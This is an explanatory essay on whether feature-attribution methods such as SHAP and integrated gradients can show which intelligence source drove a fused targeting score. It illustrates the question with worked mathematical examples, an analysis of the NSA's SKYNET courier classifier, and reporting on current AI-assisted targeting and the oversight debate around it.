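# Can feature attribution show which intelligence source drove a targeting score?

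## How a fused score is built and what feature attribution reports

Feature attribution is a family of methods for dividing one output of a machine-learning model among its inputs. Much of the work on it is civilian. For example, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to use one such method to pick the reasons it must legally give when it refuses someone credit. The same methods apply to military systems that combine intercepted communications, movement data and records of who contacts whom into a single number for a person or place. That number is a fused score, and each data stream that goes into it is a source.

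If one man's score is high, the reviewer who has to accept or reject what it suggests will want to know which source produced it, because that determines what to check next. An intercept may have been badly translated, or a movement track may come from a phone that two brothers share. Under the standard in the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023), intelligence should convey how good the information and its source are, and how much confidence they deserve. The publication adds that in irregular warfare, analysts should take care to validate the credibility of sources, since adversaries deceive. A reviewer cannot assess the quality or credibility of the sources from a fused score alone.

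### From several streams to one number

A classifier takes a fixed list of numbers, called features, so developers first have to turn each source into features. Intercepts might supply the number of night-time calls per week, movement data the number of nights away from home, and the contact network the share of a person's calls that go to people already under suspicion. Each person's features form one row. The developers fit a model to rows they have labels for, such as whether the person is a known courier, and the fitted model turns each new row into a score. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme scored phone users in Pakistan in roughly this way.

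By this point the sources have dropped out of the calculation. The model has columns, and nothing in the arithmetic marks column 7 as an intercept and column 31 as a movement record. With a linear model one can still work backwards. Its score is

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d,$$

so each feature adds its coefficient times its value, and anyone with the list of columns can group the terms by source. Even this simple reading contains a hidden choice, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out: it compares the feature's value with zero, and zero may be a strange thing to compare with. Neural networks and tree ensembles (large sets of decision trees whose outputs the software combines) perform far too many operations for anybody to see a feature's role in the parameters. Attribution methods exist mainly for models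 of that kind.

### Why the sources overlap

Dividing a score would be fairly easy if the sources varied independently of one another. In intelligence work they seldom do.

Several sensors often detect the same behaviour. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) gives the example of an enemy tank. People can see it, infrared sensors can detect its heat, signals-intelligence sensors can detect its radios, and radar can follow it when it moves. Similarly, a man who drives to a weekly meeting appears in the movement data and, if analysts infer contacts from who was near whom, in the contact network as well.

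Sources can also overlap because they rely on the same equipment. One phone may provide the content of a call, the location of the cell tower that carried it and the number at the other end, which the system records as intercept, movement and contact data. If the owner lends the phone to a cousin for a month, all three change together, so agreement among them is worth little more than one observation.

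Collection practice also links the sources. The UK Ministry of Defence defines cueing as using one sensor to guide the collection of another. Its note describes a sequence that starts with possible radio activity in an area. Long-range imaging shows whether anyone is there, radar tracks movement out of the area, and a platform with a video camera then identifies what is moving. Cueing is a sensible way to find a target, since no single sensor guarantees success, but it makes credit harder to divide among the sources afterwards. In a system that works this way on people, rich movement data exist only for those with suspicious intercepts.

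Better software does not remove the overlap. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) makes this point about a model that tracks students' learning from how they use a tutoring program. According to the paper, the behavioural features correlate because of how students interact with the program, and no choice of estimator can change that. An intelligence agency has slightly more room to reduce the overlap, because it could in principle collect through separate devices or without cueing. But by the time a score reaches a reviewer, the data have already been collected.

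### Three meanings of "which source mattered"

When sources overlap, the reviewer's question can mean three different things. The reviewer may be asking which inputs the model uses to calculate the score, which sources contain evidence about the man, or whether the score would stay about the same if a source were removed.

A feature can count as evidence even when a model's formula doesn't use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 people to build a linear model that predicts death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and they deliberately left out body mass index. Body mass index still counts as evidence because it rises and falls with waist circumference and other features the model uses. One version of SHAP, a method explained below, gave it no credit, while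 another gave it some.

Both answers are useful, and the same paper has a test case for each. In the first, the researchers modelled loan defaults at LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and let hypothetical applicants reset up to ten features to the average value, in the order an attribution method ranked them. The ranking that kept to the formula reduced the predicted risk much faster. In the second, they used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, fitted a model and checked which ranking recovered more of the 40. The ranking that spread credit over correlated genes did better, partly because the model was a Lasso, a kind of regression that tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest.

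An auditor who checks whether a targeting system works as its makers claim is in the position of the loan applicant, who wants to change what the bank's model does. A reviewer deciding about one man seems closer to the biologist, who wants to learn about cells and does not care which of several equally good models the software fit.

Survival is the meaning on which a cautious reviewer might act most directly: if the intercepts proved worthless, would the man still be on the list? Two measures, which Shanklin and colleagues take from earlier research on text models, put this into numbers. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score and $R$ the set of inputs that an explanation names as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when one deletes $R$,

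$$s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),$$

and sufficiency is the fall when one keeps $R$ and deletes everything else,

$$s(x)-s(x^{R}).$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency values, but the two measures can conflict when sources provide overlapping evidence. Suppose a model gives a high score if either a man's intercepts or his movements look suspicious, and both do. Deleting the intercepts doesn't lower his score, which makes them look irrelevant. Keeping only the intercepts doesn't lower it either, which makes them look like the full explanation. Shanklin and colleagues prove more generally that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

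A source can also be removed by blanking its columns in the existing model or by training a new model without them. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* removes the top-ranked features, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy on held-out data. A retrained model can recover some of the lost accuracy from information the remaining features share with the missing ones, which the existing model cannot do. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) makes a related distinction between sensitivity, which is how far the output moves when a feature changes, and predictiveness, which is how much the feature helps to predict. It classes every existing method for explaining single predictions, apart from its own, as measuring sensitivity. A reviewer who reads such an explanation as a statement about predictive value is therefore probably misreading it. *MCIR* (2026), a paper on attribution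 with dependent features, observes that importance measures with different targets may even rank the features differently, so one measure cannot substitute for another.

### The Shapley value

The most studied way of dividing a score comes from game theory. In the 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work on a given day. How much of the profit should each employee get? Call the employees players, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ of them, and let $v(S)$ be the payoff when only the group $S$ turns up, with $v(\varnothing)=0$. Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, was to let the players arrive one at a time, note how much the payoff rises when player $i$ comes in, and average that rise over all possible orders of arrival:

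$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what player $i$ adds to an existing group $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The players before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, those after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, and all $n$ players in $n!$ ways.

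In a two-player example, player 1 earns 4 alone, player 2 earns 2 alone, and the two earn 10 together.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, then 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

The shares add up to 10. Each player gets what it earns alone plus half of the 4 that only the pair can earn.

The average loses information. If either player alone earns 10 and both together also earn 10, each gets a Shapley value of 5. Each also gets 5 if neither earns anything alone but the pair earns 10. The Shapley values are therefore the same whether one player is enough to earn the 10 or both are needed.

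*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players, who can join in six possible orders. The players earn 7, 11 and 14 alone, a total of 32, but only 25 together. Their Shapley values are about 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3. Each player's value is lower than what it earns alone because the players' contributions overlap, much as those of intelligence sources do when they record the same behaviour.

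Shapley's formula is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the full payoff, $\sum_i\phi_i(v)=v(N)$.
- *Symmetry*: if players $i$ and $j$ add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- *Dummy*: if player $i$ adds nothing to any group, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- *Additivity*: if one merges two games by summing their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

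A game with $n$ players has $2^n$ groups, so the computation grows quickly, and Sarpong and Commey judge exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software for larger models either samples some of the orders or uses shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

### From players to features: SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to machine learning under the name SHAP. The players are now features, and the payoff is the model's output for one particular input. One obstacle stands in the way. A classifier with 30 columns needs 30 numbers, so it has no output for "night-time calls and nothing else". Somebody has to supply a value function, a rule that fixes what the model would output if only some of the features were known. Lundberg and Lee chose the expected output given the known features:

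$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S].$$

When no feature is known, this is the average score over the population. When all of them are known, it is the man's own score. SHAP values divide the distance between the two,

$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+\sum_i\phi_i,$$

which is the efficiency axiom again, measured from the average score instead of from zero. If the average person scores 0.2 and this man scores 0.9, the features share out 0.7 among them, and some shares may be negative.

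Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one explanation of this additive form meets a short list of reasonable conditions, but the proof applies only after a value function has been chosen. Sarpong and Commey stress that this choice is open and affects the results, and different versions of SHAP give different numbers when the inputs are correlated. Their survey concludes that no feature attribution is free of assumptions.

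The dummy axiom applies to the game $v$ rather than to the model $f$, so a feature that $f$ never uses can still affect $v$ and receive credit if knowing it changes what one should expect of the features $f$ does use. This is how body mass index could receive credit in a mortality model that did not contain it.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, divide the output differently. Their method starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information; for an image classifier they suggest a black image. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$. At every point on the way the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes with feature $i$. The method averages this rate along the line and multiplies it by the distance that feature $i$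 has to cover:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The results add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, which the paper calls completeness. A feature that the function does not depend on always gets zero, and unlike in SHAP, this guarantee concerns the model itself. Two features that are interchangeable in the function get equal shares if they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The method needs gradients, so it suits neural networks but not decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

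If $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the input is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$, the line from baseline to input runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on this line. Integrating $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.5, and by symmetry $x_2$ gets the same. The Shapley values with this baseline are also 0.5 each, because the product is 0 when either feature is at its baseline value.

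Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different results. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value assigns one half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". Changing the baseline can also change the shares.

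### Faithfulness and non-identifiability

An attribution can follow its formula exactly and still mislead the person who reads it. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They suggest this may be the worst case, and it would probably be no better for a targeting reviewer.

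Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If a reviewer finds it plausible that intercepts drove a score, that is evidence of what the reviewer expected. They also think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because simplifying the model loses information, so they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

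Non-identifiability is a separate problem that comes from the data and occurs when they fit several different answers equally well. In a regression with strongly correlated inputs, different coefficients can reach the same accuracy, so credit may fall somewhat arbitrarily on one input or another, as Chen and colleagues note in the 2022 survey. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) develops this difficulty into a theorem about feature rankings. An explanation may therefore be entirely faithful to the model under review, even though an equally accurate model fitted to the same records would have led to a different explanation.

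### A running example with three sources

A small artificial example illustrates this. Each source supplies one feature: $I$ for intercepts, $M$ for movement and $C$ for contacts. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 across the population, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Any two features have an assumed correlation of 0.9, which is high so that the effects are easy to see. The best linear guess of $M$ from $I$ is then $0.9I$, which accounts for 81% of the variance in $M$.

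The man under review has $I=M=C=1$. Three models could have produced his score (the letter C is already taken by contacts):

| Model | Formula | His score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3I$ | 3 |
| B | $3M$ | 3 |
| D | $I+M+C$ | 3 |

The models give him exactly the same score and give everybody else fairly similar scores. Across the whole population, the scores from A and B correlate at 0.9, and those from D correlate with either at about 0.97. With a modest number of labelled cases and some noise in the labels, developers could have trouble telling which model is best.

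Suppose the system runs on model A, whose formula uses only the intercepts. Movement and contacts are still evidence about the man, because each is a good guide to what the intercepts contain. How much the score changes without intercepts therefore depends on how they are removed. If a technician sets $I$ to its average of 0 and doesn't change the model, the score falls from 3 to 0. Suppose instead that the agency loses its intercepts and fits a new linear model to the other two sources. If model A is correct, so that the expected outcome is $3I$, then with plenty of data the new formula is about $1.42M+1.42C$, and the man scores 2.84.

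## What went into the SKYNET classifier and what targeting reviewers see today

The three sources in that example are invented. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), is the best documented real system of this kind. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of twenty slides that agency staff prepared in June 2012. Edward Snowden leaked them and The Intercept (2015) published them. The agency wanted to find the couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It knew of a handful of phones that it believed couriers used, and its analysts asked whether they could use phone records alone to find other phones that "behave similarly".

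### From phone records to 80 features

The analysts scanned about 55 million selectors, the agency's word for identifiers such as phone numbers. Each had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The analysts used call metadata, which covered who called whom, when, and through which cell tower, but not what was said. From this they computed 80 features for each selector, describing daily routine, social network and travel. The full list is not public. One feature counted the distinct cell towers a phone had used, and the couriers' phones had used more than a typical Pakistani phone. Another was the average number of incoming voice calls a day.

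The Intercept published a second presentation on the same day, also called *SKYNET* (2015), which gives a better idea of what the wider programme looked for. The programme sought people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month. It also looked for phones that only received calls, phones that were often switched off, and people who kept swapping SIM cards or handsets. Other questions in the presentation were whom a traveller called on arrival and whether he was one or two hops (links in a chain of calls) from a suspect.

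The courier classifier did not follow calls outwards from known numbers (call chaining), as its developers stressed, so a man could score highly without ever having phoned a suspect. The wider SKYNET programme did look at links to suspects. A reviewer who asked how much contacts had contributed to "the SKYNET score" would therefore need to know which analysis had produced it.

### Seven known phones

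The developers first tried a simple method. They averaged the features of the known couriers into one typical profile, the centroid, and scored every other selector by how close it came. In early tests the equal error rate, the error rate when the share of false alarms equals the share of missed couriers, was between 10% and 20%. The method did much worse when the developers compared the couriers with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which were harder to tell apart from them.

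They then turned to a random forest, a type of tree ensemble. Software fits each tree to a random sample of the rows and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. This spreads the splits across correlated features, because when one is unavailable, the software can use another.

The developers had seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM card identity for known couriers. They held out one pair at a time, trained the forest on the other six and on randomly drawn Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers, and checked how highly the held-out pair scored. Later they enlarged the training set by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collecting the mobile numbers.

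| Method | Features | False alarms when half the couriers are missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Selectors already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid | All | 20% | 1/18,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Centroid | Outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | Outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
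| Random forest, with numbers from reports | Outgoing | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

"Outgoing" presumably means features computed from outgoing calls and messages. The layout of the original table suggests but does not confirm that both random forest results used only those features. If so, the incoming calls shown on an earlier slide did not contribute to the best-known error rates.

The two very low rates are based on small numbers of phones. The developers measured false alarms on 100,000 selectors, so 0.18% is 180 phones and 0.008% is eight. The courier data had seven pairs, which may have belonged to fewer than seven people. If one courier owned two of the phones, holding out one would have left the other in the training data.

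The ranking measure rests on even less. Mean reciprocal rank takes one divided by each held-out courier's position in the list and averages the results. If the average runs over the seven pairs, one courier in first place would already bring it to at least 1/7, so none of them came first. One courier in second place, with the other six far down the list, would give

$$\frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{14},$$

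which is the figure for the enlarged training set. A single phone may account for nearly all of it. By this measure the added training data made the forest slightly worse. The closing slide hides this, because it lists the lower false-alarm rate of 0.008% next to a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which belongs to the forest without the added data.

Across all 55 million selectors, a false-alarm rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones, and a rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag about 4,400. If 100 of the selectors belonged to couriers, a number chosen only for illustration, the forest with the lower rate would find 50 of them among roughly 4,450 flagged phones. About one flagged phone in 90 would then be a courier's.

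### What an attribution would have credited

The slides contain no feature attributions, and SHAP did not yet exist in 2012. Anyone who had computed SHAP values for this forest would have faced a severe non-identifiability problem.

Each forest in the hold-out test had six courier phones to learn from and up to 80 features. Take a feature that has nothing to do with being a courier, and split the population at its median. Six unrelated phones all fall on the same side with probability

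$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6=\tfrac{1}{32}.$$

Among 80 such features, one would expect two or three to put all six couriers on one side by chance. The forest can use these as readily as the meaningful ones, and a faithful attribution would show that it did. A reviewer would then read, for example, that the length of a man's Thursday calls had raised his score, with no indication that the feature had separated the six couriers only by chance.

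Enlarging the training set eased that difficulty but introduced another. From the reports that mentioned couriers, the developers kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns in a phone-tracking tool called SmartTracker. A number therefore had to show unusual travel to enter the training data as a courier. A forest fitted to these examples will rely on travel at least partly because analysts selected for it. If an attribution gave travel half the credit for a high score, it could describe the forest accurately, but a reviewer could still learn very little from it about how couriers behave. Nothing in the attribution would reveal that the examples had been selected for travel.

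The developers were encouraged by how many high-scoring selectors the agency had already "tasked", meaning placed under surveillance. Their best forest put 21 of these in its top 500, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. This is weaker support than it seems because, according to The Intercept, the visible part of that list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist". The agency may also have begun watching some of them because of travel patterns in the same phone records, in which case the forest was partly reproducing earlier decisions.

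### The journalist near the top

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to him, though it was not necessarily the highest-scoring of all 55 million. The analysts put a terrorist watch-list number next to his photograph, labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera.

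Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. His work explains the pattern, because he had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received recorded messages from him, including a cassette delivered by a man with a half-covered face. Peter Bergen, a journalist who also interviewed bin Laden and had known Zaidan for more than a decade, called him a first-class journalist. The watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on Zaidan before SKYNET scored him. The slides give no evidence for the designation, and the NSA declined to explain it.

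As far as anyone can tell, the random forest made no arithmetical mistake here. Zaidan's phone probably did move and make calls as a courier's would. An attribution might have shown that trips between cities and a particular calling pattern had produced the score, but that would not have helped the reviewer tell whether he was carrying messages for al-Qaeda or reporting on it. The most useful fact on the slide, "Works for Al Jazeera", was not among the behavioural features that the developers described.

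### The criticism and the replies

The slides drew wider attention in early 2016. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported the worry that the programme had mislabelled thousands of Pakistanis. It also reported that the data scientist Patrick Ball had pointed to the small number of known cases and argued that, if the agency had tested the model on the records used to train it, its accuracy estimate was worthless.

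The developers held out each pair before scoring it, so the slides answer the second point for the couriers, but not for everyone else. The developers trained the forest on 100,000 random selectors as examples of ordinary phones, and they counted false alarms on 100,000 selectors. It is unclear whether these were the same phones. Ball's first point holds either way, but if they were the same, the false-alarm rates are too low, because a random forest tends to do very well on rows it has already seen.

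Other replies concerned how the scores were used. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins, in The Guardian, questioned whether and how SKYNET had contributed to targeting. The article considers it unlikely that the programme chose targets alone and more likely that analysts and commanders treated its results as one of several kinds of intelligence. The second presentation fits that reading, since it provides for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. However, Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata."

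So the figure of several thousand is an estimate of how many phones a threshold would wrongly flag in a population, not a count of people who were attacked or even examined by an analyst. But if SKYNET was one source among several, the reviewer has a new difficulty, because the same phone's records could enter the decision twice, once through the score and again when an analyst looked up the man's calls and thought they seemed suspicious too.

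### Three kinds of evidence from one phone

SKYNET's information on travel, calling habits and contacts all came from one source, bulk phone records. According to the second presentation, the agency obtained these records from the major Pakistani phone companies through a data flow called DEMONSPIT and passed them to the systems that ran the analyses. ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a catalogue entry for that presentation, likewise describes the programme as applying location, routine and travel analysis to bulk phone data.

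The analysts inferred movement from the cell towers in these records, habits from the times and durations, and contacts from the numbers. They also inferred some contacts from the location data, by treating phones at the same tower at the same time as a possible meeting. When a man's travel, habits and contacts all looked suspicious, all three signs came from the same set of records.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the phone is not the man's, because he lent it to somebody or because a shopkeeper registered it in the wrong name. Call this chance $q$. The probability that he is a courier, given the records, is then

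$$(1-q)\,P(\text{courier}\mid\text{records, his phone})+q\,P(\text{courier}\mid\text{someone else's phone}).$$

This cannot rise much above 80%, even if the records would be conclusive for the phone's real user, because the last probability is tiny. Having 80 suspicious features from the records instead of three doesn't change that limit. Suppose the agency had instead tracked him through three unrelated devices, each with its own 20% chance of belonging to someone else. The probability that all three belonged to someone else would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, so the limit would rise to about 99%.

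No attribution method can distinguish numbers collected from three devices from the same numbers collected from a single phone. SHAP needs the model, the man's row of features and a set of background data. Integrated gradients needs the model, the row and a baseline. Neither calculation uses a number's provenance, meaning where it came from and through what steps, so two agencies with the same model and the same numbers will get exactly the same attributions, even if they collected the numbers differently.

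Some versions of SHAP account for correlations in the background data. Sources with a common origin may be correlated there, but so may independent ones. A drone and an informant following the same man will produce correlated reports because he has regular habits, and their agreement still has some value as evidence, since they are unlikely to mistake his identity in the same way. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a strong correlation alone whether two sources share an origin.

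Developers could keep the collection history of every feature and display it beside the score, for example as "movement, calls and contacts: one phone". This would be more useful than adding a column that marks features from the same device, because an attribution would report how far that column moved the score, which is not what the reviewer needs to know. The history could be displayed with any attribution method or with none. Showing results source by source, which a later section examines, also depends on it, because someone has to decide what counts as one source before software can score it.

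### What reviewers see now

There is nothing as detailed as the SKYNET slides for current systems. The best-known successor is Lavender, an Israeli system that Dawn describes as scoring people from 0 to 100 using data such as family ties and intercepted calls. The main account is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. Intelligence officers told Abraham that the army did not require them to check why the machine had chosen a person or to examine the raw data behind the choice. They often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

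The Israeli military rejected this description, saying that it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on how much the software decided. Under either account, a reviewer would need to know whether the sources that agreed about a man were really separate, and neither mentions a display that would help the reviewer check.

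US forces used AI on a much larger scale in the 2026 war with Iran. They struck more than 13,000 targets, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. Lyngaas, reporting for CNN, says that software from contractors such as Palantir takes in satellite data, signals intelligence and other material, which tools such as Anthropic's Claude sift to flag possible targets. The main platform is the Maven Smart System. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven's engineers had worked alongside military users to build tools around the way people decide under pressure. Stanley also said that the number of users quadrupled during the war and that targeting coordination became faster.

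None of this shows what appears on the reviewer's screen, and members of Congress have also had trouble finding out. After a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 175 people, most of them children, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped select the school and whether a person had verified the target, as Common Dreams reported. By then, military investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake. The lawmakers were still asking whether AI had contributed, so the case is not evidence about how well explanations work. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* found that even the members who oversee the armed forces could not say what role AI played in the Iran strikes. One of them, the Republican Rob Wittman, was still confident that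 a human was in the loop.

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 doubted that this was enough. They told Congress that human approval may not ensure human control over AI-supported decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was probably the hearing recorded in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body. The commission heard five witnesses, including experts from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, and entered Abraham's article on Lavender into the record.

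No known public document shows a fielded targeting system using SHAP, integrated gradients or any similar method. Some systems may use one, since the interfaces are mostly secret. But the public evidence does not support claims that such explanations already help or mislead targeting reviewers.

### A fictional reviewer with three minutes

The closest thing to a public picture of a review screen is Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story about an attack in an unnamed war. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, says the technology in it is real. In the story, a phone enters an area under surveillance and sends a text, which software translates as containing the words "launching soon". Registration data link the phone to a 30-year-old called Christo. A scoring system rates him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, which is the threshold for treating him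 as a member. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating.

The screen lists the evidence by type. Two of Christo's Facebook posts may endorse the enemy army. About 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to that army, and he has phoned its members six times in two weeks. Cameras have placed him near a large base three times. The analyst scrolls through machine-translated posts, runs short of time, skips the rest and confirms the score.

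Airwars gives the items without weights. A feature attribution would add them, which might help. If the Facebook posts had contributed almost nothing, the analyst could have spent the three minutes on the phone calls. But a brother in the army would be enough to explain the calls, some of the shared connections and the visits to the base, and an attribution would list these as separate contributions. It would also treat the translation as correct. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that targeting tools chain together several algorithms, each with its own flaws. An attribution for the last algorithm divides the score among the outputs of the earlier ones. If the phrase "launching soon" receives most of the credit, the analyst learns that the phrase mattered, but not that the translation software misread a regional dialect.

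Research prototypes have come closer to showing which source mattered. In *VADR*, Harrison Taylor, Alun Preece and colleagues (2020) adapted existing explanation methods to neural networks that combine video with sound, to let users see which of the two contributed more to a decision and which parts of the recording were relevant. They worked within a research alliance of the British and US militaries and had situations like surveillance in mind, but they tested the method on recognising everyday activities. They also did not attempt the harder test of separating three columns computed from one phone's records, which are not from different instruments as video and sound are.

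### Whether to require explanations

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. When Just Security wrote about SKYNET, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual said there was no such legal presumption. The department changed the manual in July 2023 to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This supports the legal case for explanations, because a reviewer applying such a rule to a fused score has to know how much doubt lies behind the score, and that depends on what went into it.

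A more specific reason, also from Just Security, is that metadata analysis could in practice replace the legal test for when a civilian may be attacked with one based on whom somebody knows. Under the legal test, civilians lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Metadata analysis looks largely at associations and at resemblance to other people. If an attribution showed that most of a man's score came from contact features, the reviewer would have grounds to object that the score measured whom he knew rather than what he did. This would hold even if the exact shares were uncertain, as long as every reasonable way of computing them put contact features well ahead.

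Nathan Gabriel Wood is more sceptical in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024). Wood argues that explainability mostly helps the people who design and repair systems, and matters much less to those who use them in the field. It could even do harm if users come to believe that an explainable system makes fewer mistakes. Wood does not oppose such explanations but would put more effort into how people and machines work together.

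SKYNET supports much of this argument. A developer who saw travel dominate the attributions might have traced this to how the analysts chose the extra training numbers, and could have fixed it. But the reviewer looking at Zaidan's name needed to know about his job. Wood's warning about false confidence is an empirical claim, and the experiments on fraud analysts and clinicians discussed later bear on it more directly than any military evidence does. The argument is weakest where a reviewer can act on the attribution, for instance by asking for a second translation of the one intercept a score depends on.

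Official rules require people to understand AI systems but don't prescribe a method. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI include one called "traceable", which CounterPunch quotes as requiring personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The principle also calls for auditable data sources, which is closer to provenance than to feature attribution. The UK Ministry of Defence has had a similar principle since 2022, under which the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and developers must design the systems to make this possible. An agency could satisfy either principle through good documentation and training without ever showing a reviewer why a particular man scored highly.

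In the United States, even these requirements may not last. The policy researcher Tsotniashvili pointed out to Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without asking Congress. Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, has so far not covered software that only helps people plan missions and pick targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend it to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

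## One score explained by several versions of SHAP

None of these rules prescribes a method, so an agency that wanted to show reviewers SHAP values would have to choose a version itself. When sources overlap, that choice can greatly change how much of a score each source is credited with. The man in the running example scores 3, and his intercepts, movements and contacts are each one standard deviation above average. Under model A ($3I$), one common version of SHAP attributes the whole score to his intercepts, while another attributes little more than a third of it to them.

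### Two ways to fill in the missing sources

Both versions fill in the unknown features with values from other people's rows, run the model on each combined row and average the outputs. They differ in whose rows they use.

Marginal SHAP uses everybody's:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

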